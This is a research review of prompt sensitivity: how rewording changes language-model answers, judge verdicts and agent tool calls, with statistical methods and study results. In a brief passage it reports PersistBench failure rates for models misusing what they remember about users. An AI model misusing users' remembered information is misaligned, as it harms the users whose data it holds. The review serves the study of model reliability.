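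A tester can directly count the tasks whose outcome changes, which gives the flip rate. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure misses shifts in a model's probabilities that leave its preferred answer the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 for that answer. The flip rate is also hard to interpret without reruns, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task, whatever the wording, would change outcome on about 32 of 100 tasks from one run to the next.

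### Subtracting the rerun baseline

To separate wording from chance, the tester runs each wording at least twice. Let $D(A,B)$ be the average distance between a run of wording $A$ and a run of wording $B$, and let $D(A,A)$ and $D(B,B)$ be the average distances between different runs of the same wording. The excess disagreement is

$$E = D(A,B) - \frac{D(A,A) + D(B,B)}{2}.$$

If runs of different wordings are 0.20 apart on average, runs of the first wording 0.10 apart, and runs of the second 0.14 apart, the rerun baseline is the mean of the last two, 0.12, and the excess is $0.20 - 0.12 = 0.08$. The tester can use any of the distances above, as long as it is the same one throughout.

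Raj and colleagues use a closely related statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy. When the distance is 1 minus a similarity score, their statistic is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2D(A,B) - D(A,A) - D(B,B) = 2E,$$

or 0.16 in this example. If the similarity score meets certain mathematical conditions, the true value of $E$ can't be negative, although an estimate from a few runs can be. Raj and colleagues warn that scores built directly on edit distance may not meet those conditions. They replace them with one that adds up over all the ways of lining up two runs instead of taking only the best.

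An excess of 0.08 can reflect a large difference in success rates. Suppose the distance between two runs is 0 when they have the same outcome and 1 when one succeeds and the other fails. Then $E = (p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two success rates. A fall from 80% to 70% produces an excess of only 0.01, while an excess of 0.08 requires a gap of about 28 percentage points. The success rates are therefore worth reporting too, and they also show which wording did better.

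Reruns are still needed when the temperature is set to zero. The load on a server can change the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding then slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word. When two words are nearly tied, this shift can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may differ. Rabanser and colleagues add that reasoning models do not let users set the temperature.

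In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) show how large the remaining variation can be. They asked 25 language models to judge texts, running 24 of the models at temperature zero. When a model received the same prompt twice, it gave the same verdict 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Each verdict was a single word or digit, whereas an agent that makes a dozen calls has many more chances to diverge.

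### How JudgeSense separates wording from noise

JudgeSense contains 880 items in four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each item to each model four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The text to be judged stayed the same. They then computed

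$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}},$$

where $\mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the rate of agreement between the two wordings and $\mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the rate of agreement between repeats. This is excess disagreement with the sign reversed. The average loss from rewording was 0.181 for coherence, 0.057 for facts, 0.045 for preferred responses and 0.034 for relevance.

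The subtraction can mislead when a model is very noisy, because a model already close to guessing has little agreement left to lose. On coherence, Claude Haiku gave the same verdict on 99.8% of repeats and 79.2% of rewordings, a loss of about 21 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same verdict on 67.0% of repeats and 61.6% of rewordings, a loss of 5.4 points. By this measure DeepSeek looks about four times as stable, yet its verdicts were less consistent than Haiku's on both repeats and rewordings.

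Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore interpreted only results where agreement between repeats was at least 0.90, which left 87 of 98 combinations of model and task. They acknowledge that this filter could bias the averages because it uses one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Without the filter, the loss on coherence falls from 0.181 to 0.158. They chose the 0.90 cut-off after a pilot, not in advance.

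Much of the large loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell by 59%, to 0.074. The number of possible values is likely to affect measurements of agents too, because a full trajectory can vary in far more ways than a success-or-failure result. An excess of 0.08 in tool names and an excess of 0.08 in outcomes are therefore not equally serious.

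The setting also affected the results. The researchers tested Claude Haiku again inside an agent program, which sent it items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. Agreement between repeats on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and the measured loss from rewording fell from 0.206 to 0.124. This was one model in one program, but it is a good reason to measure an agent in the setup its users will have.

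### What a valid test requires

An estimated excess may be above zero by luck. A permutation test checks this by asking how large the excess would be if the labels on the runs were meaningless. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, set out the procedure for text outputs:

1. Run each wording $k$ times and compute the statistic.
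2. Pool the $2k$ outputs and divide them at random into two groups of $k$.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat this for many random divisions.
4. Find the share of divisions that give a value at least as large as the original one. This is the p-value.

The tester has to shuffle the outputs rather than the distances between them. Five runs of each wording give 25 distances between wordings, but these come from only ten runs, and one odd run affects five of them. Treating all 25 as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A high p-value means only that the chosen similarity score revealed no difference. Rauba and colleagues also stress that it does not show that two wordings have the same effect.

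A test with too few runs cannot give a significant result. With three runs per wording, there are only ten ways to split the pooled runs into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value for excess disagreement is 0.10. With four runs per wording, there are 35 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

A single task provides little evidence about an agent in general, so most studies use many. The task should then be the unit of replication. Running ten tasks 100 times each gives very precise information about those ten tasks, not 1,000 independent observations. Raj and colleagues compute one value per task and estimate the uncertainty from how much these values vary. Yagubyan concedes that modeling tasks as a random sample would have been more appropriate than the paper's simpler analysis.

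The effect on sample size can be large. Suppose a "round" means two runs of each wording on one task. With $T$ tasks and $K$ rounds per task, the standard error of the average excess is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{round}}^2}{TK}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is the true variation between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{round}}$ is the noise in one round. Extra rounds reduce only the second term. Take 0.2 and 0.4 as illustrative values. Twenty tasks with 100 rounds each need 8,000 runs and give a standard error of 0.046. A hundred tasks with two rounds each need 800 runs and give 0.035.

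By a common rule, which Bellibatlu and colleagues use, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. With the same illustrative values and two rounds per task, detecting an excess of 0.08 would take about 150 tasks. In JudgeSense, 36 of the 87 readable results were smaller than the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, so a low figure there is weak evidence of stability. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) instead starts with a 95% chance of detecting a given difference in a model's rate of compliance, then computes the smallest sample that achieves it.

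Tasks may themselves come in groups. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from only 50 topics, though recalculating by topic did not change the conclusions. Models from one vendor often share training data and methods, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the 25 judges by their eight vendors. This did change the conclusions, leaving only the losses on coherence and fact-checking clearly above 0.02, the smallest loss they considered to matter. They prefer this threshold to a test against zero because any two prompts are likely to produce slightly different behaviour, and a large enough sample will always reveal the difference.

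Wording can also be a shared source of error. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had language models play consumers and say whether they would buy a product. They split 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two halves and tested for a difference in demand. Both halves described the same product, so there was no real difference to find. Yet two standard tests, which should give false alarms 5% of the time, did so more than 80% of the time in some configurations. A phrase that appealed to one simulated consumer tended to appeal to the others, so their answers were not independent. A similar problem would arise if a tester changed "Book me" to "Get me" in all 100 tasks, because the result would mostly reflect that substitution rather than rewording in general.

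They solve this by averaging over the consumers first, then treating each wording as one observation and randomly reversing the signs of the differences to see what chance would produce. With five wordings there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 and the test can't reach the usual 5% level. With six wordings, the smallest is 0.031. Helm and Priebe found that, for nearly every model, 20 wordings with five repeats each detected real differences better than five wordings with 20 repeats each, and part of that gain must come from avoiding this limit.

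A claim about the effect of a particular kind of rewording needs a comparison with ordinary rewordings, as well as with reruns. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Ordinary paraphrases changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not enough to show bias. Likewise, a tester who thinks that polite requests make an agent behave differently should compare them with neutral rewordings that change about as many words.

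### Average and worst wording

Suppose one agent books the right flight every time under nine wordings and never under a tenth, while another succeeds in 90% of runs under every wording. Both have an average success rate of 90%. Users of the second agent can usually fix a failure by trying again, but a user who gives the first agent the tenth wording will fail every time they repeat it. The worst-case rate, $\min_w p_w$, where $p_w$ is the success rate under wording $w$, is 0 for the first agent and 90% for the second.

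The result depends on whether the tester takes the minimum across rewordings for each task or for the whole set. Say there are 100 tasks and ten styles of rewording, and each style causes failures on a different ten tasks. Every style has a success rate of 90%, so the minimum for the whole set is 90%. But the agent fails each task under one of the styles, so the minimum for every task is zero.

Chance affects a minimum more than it affects an average. If an agent has a 90% chance of success under every wording and the tester runs each of ten wordings once, there is a 65% chance that at least one run will fail. The worst-case success rate would then appear to be zero, even though wording has no effect. To account for this, the tester can compare the worst of ten wordings with the worst of ten equally large batches of reruns of a single wording, or pick the worst wording from one set of runs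 and estimate its success rate from a fresh set.

A worst-case figure means little without the number of wordings tested, because adding wordings can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. The average is a fair guide to everyday use if the tested wordings resemble what users write. For an agent that buys non-refundable tickets, the worst wording deserves more attention, because a user who happens to use it may not get the money back.

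## Experiments on single answers

Questions with known answers are easier to score than bookings, so most research on wording has used models that only answer questions. Researchers call the effect of wording on a model's answers prompt sensitivity. The best-known early figure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), who changed layout details such as capitals, spaces and separators. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Also in 2024, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found large differences between versions of an instruction and called for testing with many prompts. Since then, models have had much more training in following varied instructions, and researchers have begun to doubt the scoring behind the early results.

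### Rigid and lenient scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice, while NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA (short facts) require free-form answers. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, paraphrased by GPT-4o, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the way of asking for a reply, but not the questions themselves. The models always output their most probable next word, which removes most random variation.

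Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by a program that compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as its next word. The program takes the most probable option as the model's answer. These probabilities are a poor guide to the model's choice if its reply would have begun with other words, such as "The correct answer is". Hua and colleagues compared this method with having Gemini 2.0 Flash read the full reply and judge whether it matched the correct answer.

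On ARC-Challenge, the open model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart. A range of 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of the four open models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond.

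Rule-based scoring can work as well as a judge if it accepts every correct form of an answer. The scoring program for MATH simplifies expressions before comparing them, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

A judge that accepted every answer would also produce no variation, so the result depends on the judge being accurate. Hua and colleagues had people grade 600 answers per benchmark, and the majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. By the human grades, however, only 73% of questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, a level of change that can't be seen in average scores. On GPQA Diamond the figure was only 52%. Those questions are very hard for a model as small as Gemma-2, so some of the variation probably comes from guessing. SimpleQA had the highest figure, 88%, but the answers graded there came from GPT-4.1-mini, which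 got about 16% of SimpleQA questions right in tests by Faghih and colleagues. Most of the agreement must therefore come from questions it got wrong every time.

The judge is also lenient about format. If a template asks for a single letter and the model writes a paragraph containing the right answer, the judge accepts it. That is reasonable when a person will read the reply, but a program that requires only the letter might crash.

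As with judges of paraphrases, the wording of the judge's prompt affects the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt moved the measured rate of harmful replies about copyright by 39.6 points. There is much less room for dispute about whether a reply matches a known answer, and Hua and colleagues got similar scores when they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead.

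### Stable averages, unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the questions and check the paraphrases. A second model tested whether each original question and its paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98% asked the same thing, depending on the benchmark.

Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points across 13 models and four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. Results for individual questions varied more than these averages. For up to 23% of questions, the most common result across wordings differed from the result for the original wording, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained at least two different results.

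Some of these differences are between a wrong answer and no answer, because a model can decline to answer on SimpleQA. GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of the questions as originally worded and on 6.8% by majority vote across wordings. Even if no question were in both groups, changes to or from a right answer would explain only 15.9 points of its 21.8% mismatch rate. The remaining changes, at least 5.9 points, must be between a wrong answer and no answer. A user might well care about those changes, but they don't represent lost knowledge.

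This study and *Flaw or Artifact?* are compatible, since both found that totals stayed fairly stable while results on individual questions changed. Neither compared the changes between wordings with a full set of reruns of the same wording, so some of those changes may be due to chance.

### Theorems in other words

Mathematical statements leave less room for dispute about the correct answer. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took 103 theorems from a library checked by Lean, a program that verifies proofs. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, such as turning $\sqrt{x} \ge 0$ into $0 \le \sqrt{x}$ or replacing "prime" with its definition. Nine models then classified each statement as true or false.

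A weak model will give inconsistent answers simply because it makes more mistakes. Thomas and Thomas therefore looked only at theorems that a model got right in their original form:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{\text{theorems right originally but wrong under some rewording}}{\text{theorems right originally}}.$$

They call this the conditional inconsistency rate. A theorem counts toward the rate if the model fails on even one of its roughly six rewordings. In the first set of 50 theorems, all nine models accepted the original wording of the same 43. On those, the rate was 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's figure would correspond to errors on roughly 9% of individual rewordings if failures were independent, but they cluster on particular theorems, so the true share is probably higher.

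Chance explains little of this flipping. Thomas and Thomas ran most of the models eight times on each item, with some randomness in their outputs, and counted a flip as systematic if a rewording succeeded in no more than a quarter of the runs. By that standard, Haiku's flip rate was still 35.4% and DeepSeek V3's was 4.0%. Six other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank. The full *FormInv* paper reports that more accurate models tended to flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.57, although the conference abstract calls the rate largely unrelated to accuracy.

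Lean verified only the original statements, and the rewordings had serious faults. In one group, 7 of 15 inspected items were wrong, often because GPT-4o had put "if and only if" into a theorem that holds in one direction. The researchers caught such errors by looking for rewordings that at least six of the nine models rejected after accepting the original. This check takes little effort and catches glaring mistakes well, but it could also discard a good paraphrase that exposes a weakness most models share. When they applied a similar check to MathCheck, another benchmark, removing four faulty paraphrases from 129 groups dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

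The test may also exaggerate how fragile the models are in ordinary use. Models without a built-in reasoning stage could write at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was too few to work through a problem. Because every theorem was true, a flip always meant rejecting a true statement. When the models had correctly rejected a false statement, rewording it led Haiku to accept it in only 14.6% of cases and Sonnet in 6.7%.

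### Medical questions

Paraphrase invariance matters in medicine because two doctors may describe the same patient differently. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) started from 200 medical questions and generated ten variations of each. They filtered the variations first with a model that tests whether two texts imply each other and then with a language-model judge, and a clinician audited the result.

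Among the 16 open models tested, medical training did not consistently make answers steadier across wordings. How much a model's confidence varied between wordings was only weakly related to whether its answer changed, so it was a poor warning sign.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) covers an earlier generation of models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several smaller medical models). They usually tolerated simple synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. The study mixes paraphrases with typos and deliberate attacks, and at least one substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", which is not a synonym. Its results are therefore weak evidence about paraphrases alone.

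In one of its examples, a model had to diagnose a patient with a chronic lung disease and return the result in JSON, a format that labels each value so that software can read it. After some words in the prompt changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis but renamed the field "answer" to "My answer is". Software looking for "answer" would not find the diagnosis, although a doctor reading the output still could.

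### Right content, wrong format

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured these two kinds of failure separately. They asked eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. Each reply had to be a JSON object containing the category, a short supporting quotation and three telling phrases. They worded the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times.

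The table shows how often three of the models produced readable JSON. The last column shows how often a rewording led to the same category as the original instructions, even if the JSON was broken.

| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% | 94–95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
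| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91–93% |

Qwen nearly always chose the same category, but two of the rewordings broke its JSON format. In one case, it listed three phrases without the brackets needed to make them a list. Randomness cannot explain this, because with the original instructions Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items. No rewording caused problems for every model. The second caused problems for Llama but not Qwen, and the third caused problems for Qwen but not Llama.

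The lenient judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* would have accepted most of Qwen's broken replies, because the category was still readable. That makes the judge a poor guide to the reliability of agents, which have to write their tool calls in a fixed format. However, these were small models, and the task was hard even before rewording. Qwen met every requirement only 50% of the time with the original instructions. Software can also force a model to produce valid JSON, which would prevent the missing brackets but not a badly chosen quotation.

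### Reasoning models and the LSAT

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which might make them less dependent on the exact prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on the American law school admission test with three prompts: a plain request for the answer, an instruction to act as an expert instructor and eliminate wrong options step by step, and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

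On 1,037 questions from ten past tests, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% across the three conditions, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Ku showed statistically that, for both models, any difference between conditions was smaller than 2 points. Two small models also showed no significant differences, but they scored 57–63% and their results varied too much to rule out a real effect.

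These are different instructions rather than paraphrases, and the exam questions stayed the same. The result is impressive in one respect, because instructions this different might be expected to affect answers more than a synonym would. But GPT-5 made so few mistakes that at most about 2.6% of its answers could have switched between right and wrong across the two conditions, so a harder test would leave more room for an effect. On a separate 77-question test, Kimi K2 Thinking got a perfect score when asked for the answer and missed three questions when told to give only a letter, a difference that could be due to chance.

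Reasoning clearly raises accuracy on hard problems, but it doesn't reliably remove the effect of wording. In *FormInv*, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had a conditional inconsistency rate of 18.4%, worse than several models that answered without reasoning first. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models score robots' performance against reworded instructions, and found that switching on reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested typos instead of paraphrases and found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy in its thinking mode than in its standard one.

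### What happens inside the model

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, and the model uses the final layer's hidden state to assign a probability to every possible next word. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) tracked equivalent prompts through these layers to see where their hidden states diverge.

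Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two such prompts at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the next word $y$. If the states are close, calculus gives an approximation:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the state. A standard inequality then limits the size of the difference:

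$$|\Delta \log \pi| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

The output can therefore change a lot only if the states are far apart or the model is very sensitive to the difference between them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly moved images of the same kind of object closer together. They conclude that language models scatter equivalent prompts instead of grouping them.

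That comparison is not quite fair. For the image classifier, they scaled every state to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done this for the language models, where the distance reaches 70, and those states may simply get longer from layer to layer. The approximation is also doubtful at that distance because it omits terms that are negligible only when the states are close. Even when the limit is high, the actual difference in output may be small.

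Their intervention is more direct evidence. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the swap, or about twelvefold in probability. Swapping a quarter of the way through the model reduced it to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way to 0.73, or about twofold. This confirms that wording affects the answer through these states. It is weaker evidence that distance itself is the cause, since copying part of one computation into another should make the results more alike.

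Some of the sensitivity may again come from format. Several of the study's 12 templates end with "Answer:", after which a letter is a natural next word, while others end with the last option. A model could give the letter a very different probability in the two cases and still choose the same answer. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the account has not been tested on the much larger models that power most agents.

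### How large the effect is now

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how paraphrasing affects accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tried three kinds of paraphrase and recorded the largest drop in accuracy on each benchmark. These drops averaged 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.88 for the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and 5.66 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy phrasing may have made some questions easier.

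Damage to the text, such as typos and split words, lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5. The default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, a far higher error rate than in most people's typing. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so all these figures include some random variation.

GPT-5 lost 5.66 points when Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions and restricted its reasoning, whereas its LSAT scores stayed nearly constant when Ku varied only the instructions and let it reason fully. Either difference in method could explain the discrepancy.

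Smaller checks on recent models mostly found little change in overall rates. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 of its cases. In one type of test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, net changes of one and four cases respectively. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' decisions across 262 reworded prompts, each approved by two independent judges. However, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generated paraphrased questions designed to expose errors, and these still caused failures in GPT-5.

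High consistency scores need the same scrutiny as low ones. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each in the original form and 30 times in each of five reformulations. Average similarity was 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1. GPT-5 appeared more consistent across reformulations than across reruns of one question, probably because the reformulation score compares averages of 30 answers, which smooths out their differences, while the rerun score compares single answers. The scores also come from embeddings, which can rate two answers as similar even when a "not" in one of them reverses its meaning.

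For models of the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation, ordinary rewording seems to change average accuracy by 0 to about 6 points. The share of individual answers that change is less certain and can be several times larger.

### From answers to actions

These experiments test only single answers, whereas an agent has to continue after its first search. Two runs that start with different searches might take increasingly different actions, or they might both settle on NY204 when they find that nothing else has seats. A 2-point drop in accuracy on single answers doesn't show which is more likely.

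An agent can also ask which airport the user prefers, or look something up instead of relying on memory. Most of these tests exclude such options or count them as failures. A sensible request for clarification, for example, earns no credit on a question-answering benchmark.

The simplest remedy, taking the most common answer across several wordings, works for only some of an agent's actions. When Faghih and colleagues tried it on single answers, GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K recovered from 89.7% to 93.6%. An agent could compare several searches in the same way, because searching changes nothing, but if it made several bookings and kept the most common one, it would still have to pay for the others.

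## Experiments on single tool calls

Single tool calls, often called function calls, are easy to test on hundreds of requests because a program can compare each call with a stored answer. That comparison also causes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording.

### "Miami, FL" and the answer key

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) tested nine models on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by how well they call tools. Llama 3.1 70B reworded each request once, and one of the researchers read 50 of the rewordings and found no change in meaning. Each model answered both the original and reworded requests. A program checked the tool name and arguments of each call against an answer key, without running the tool.

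Every model scored lower on the reworded requests, with reported drops ranging from 8% of the original score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19% for Granite 3.1, a small IBM model. But many of the errors came from the scoring rather than the models. When a rewording changed "Miami, Florida" to "Miami, FL", models sensibly passed the new form to the weather tool. The answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even "FL", but not "Miami, FL". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor traced 70–90% of the errors to mismatched argument values and concluded that the scoring caused most of the failures.

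This changes the result for Llama 3.1 70B a great deal. Its score fell from 0.965 to 0.825, so its error rate rose from 3.5% to 17.5%. If 70–90% of the errors on reworded requests are scoring errors, the real failures make up between

$$0.10 \times 17.5\% \approx 1.8\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.30 \times 17.5\% \approx 5.3\%$$

of all tasks. The error rate before rewording, 3.5%, lies inside that range, so the rewording may have done no real harm. This calculation is generous to the model, because it treats every mismatched value as a scoring error. Some could have been real mistakes, such as a wrong date, and the paper doesn't count those separately.

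The results row for Claude 3.5 Haiku can't be right. It lists a drop of 11%, but a fall from 0.925 to 0.765 is 17%. Haiku's three scores are also identical to GPT-4o-mini's, so somebody may have copied them from the wrong row.

A looser comparison would avoid the Miami problem. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two calls would produce the same result for the user, with "NYC" and "New York" as an example of equivalent values. A lenient judge like this could also accept a value that the real tool would reject.

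### A longer list of tools

In a second experiment, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original requests and lengthened the tool list from an average of 2.7 tools to 5.6. To make the additions plausible, they had one model write related requests and another write tools that would answer them, then removed any tool that duplicated an original. For example, a task about the most points scored in a single basketball game gained a tool for career points.

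The table shows scores for four of the models. The last column shows how often the model chose the wrong tool when the longer list caused a failure.

| Model | Original | Reworded request | Longer tool list | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.5% | 29% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 87.0% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 29% |

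The longer list did less damage to the scores, but more of the damage was real. The request had not changed, so a new spelling could not explain the failures, and many of them were wrong choices of tool. Asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent requested the ranking of the whole league instead of using a tool that takes the team's name. (The user could still find United in the full table, so this was a poor choice but not a useless one.)

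Wording should also matter most when a model chooses between similar tools. Suppose a model gives each of two tools a score and picks the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the first tool's lead. If one tool reports humidity and the other reports share prices, the right tool's lead might be 4, which gives it a 98% chance. A rewording that reduces the lead by 1 lowers that chance to 95%. But if both tools search for flights and differ only in whether they include connections, the lead might be 0.5, which gives a 62% chance. The same reduction lowers that chance to 38%, so the model now favors the other tool.

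The study could not detect this because it never tested the reworded requests with the longer list.

None of these studies ran a clean test, which would cross true paraphrases with a long list of similar tools, but two come closer than the rest. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered the request and the tool interface separately and together, and the separate results did not predict the combined ones. However, its altered requests include vague and self-contradictory ones, which are not paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues combined typos in the request with misleading information about the tools, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 6.9% with the misleading information alone and 6.9% with both, but it was already so low that the typos could hardly have reduced it further.

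### Requests and documentation, one at a time

The main experiment in *AgentRobustBench* changed one thing at a time. Zhou and colleagues gave 21 models 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, each of which required a tool call. Because their rewordings had to leave place names alone, the "Miami, FL" problem could rarely arise. Averaging their results over the 21 models gives these losses in accuracy:

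| Change | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tool descriptions reworded | 0.3 |
| Parameter descriptions reworded | 0.7 |
| Request reworded | 2.1 |
| Typos in the request | 7.7 |
| Similar tools added | 8.5 |

Rewording the request had a small effect, and harmless rewording of the documentation had almost none. The loss from rewording requests may be real, since 18 of the 21 models did worse, but the models all answered the same 199 tasks, and the test had no baseline from rerunning the original requests. For any single model, the margin of error on these losses is about 9 points either way, so it is hard to interpret even the largest, 8.5 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test.

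The contrast with the earlier study's drops of 8–19% supports the view that the answer key caused most of them, but doesn't prove it, because the models and most of the tasks were different.

Rewording a tool's description can still change what a model does in a particular case. A user asked a small model to book a meeting with all Tencent employees who were not travelling, and to use only one tool call. The only relevant tool listed an organisation's members. With the original description, the model fetched the list, which was the expected answer, but with the reworded one it reasoned that the tool couldn't filter by travel and made no call. Making no call was also defensible, since listing members doesn't book a meeting.

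### What training on altered tasks changed

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a model more robust. They started with ToolRL, an existing method that trains a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for correct tool names and arguments. They replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training tasks with altered ones, which included reworded text, typos, decoy tools and misleading statements about a tool's cost or speed.

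Retraining the ToolRL model raised its average accuracy across all the altered test tasks from 40.4% to 46.3%, but almost none of the gain came from paraphrased requests. Rewording had not lowered the original model's accuracy, which was 63.8% on unchanged requests and 64.3% on reworded ones. The retrained model scored 64.3% and 65.3%, respectively.

The improvement came mainly from two other areas. On tasks with misleading tool information, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 31.2%. Much of that gain depended on including such tasks in training. In a smaller experiment with equal amounts of data, accuracy was 30.3% with them and 23.0% without them. The model also recovered better when a tool returned an error, although its training had included no such errors. Zhou and colleagues think it had become more persistent. When it failed to recover, it had made no second call in 34% of cases, down from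 47%.

### Whether to call a tool at all

Wording can also affect the earlier decision of whether to use a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked six open models questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, each in five wordings. One question asked how many atoms other than hydrogen a molecule contains, which a tool could report exactly. Under four wordings, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly. The fifth wording showed the molecule before the question, and Qwen started counting atoms in prose, reached its length limit without calling the tool and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's report directly into the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

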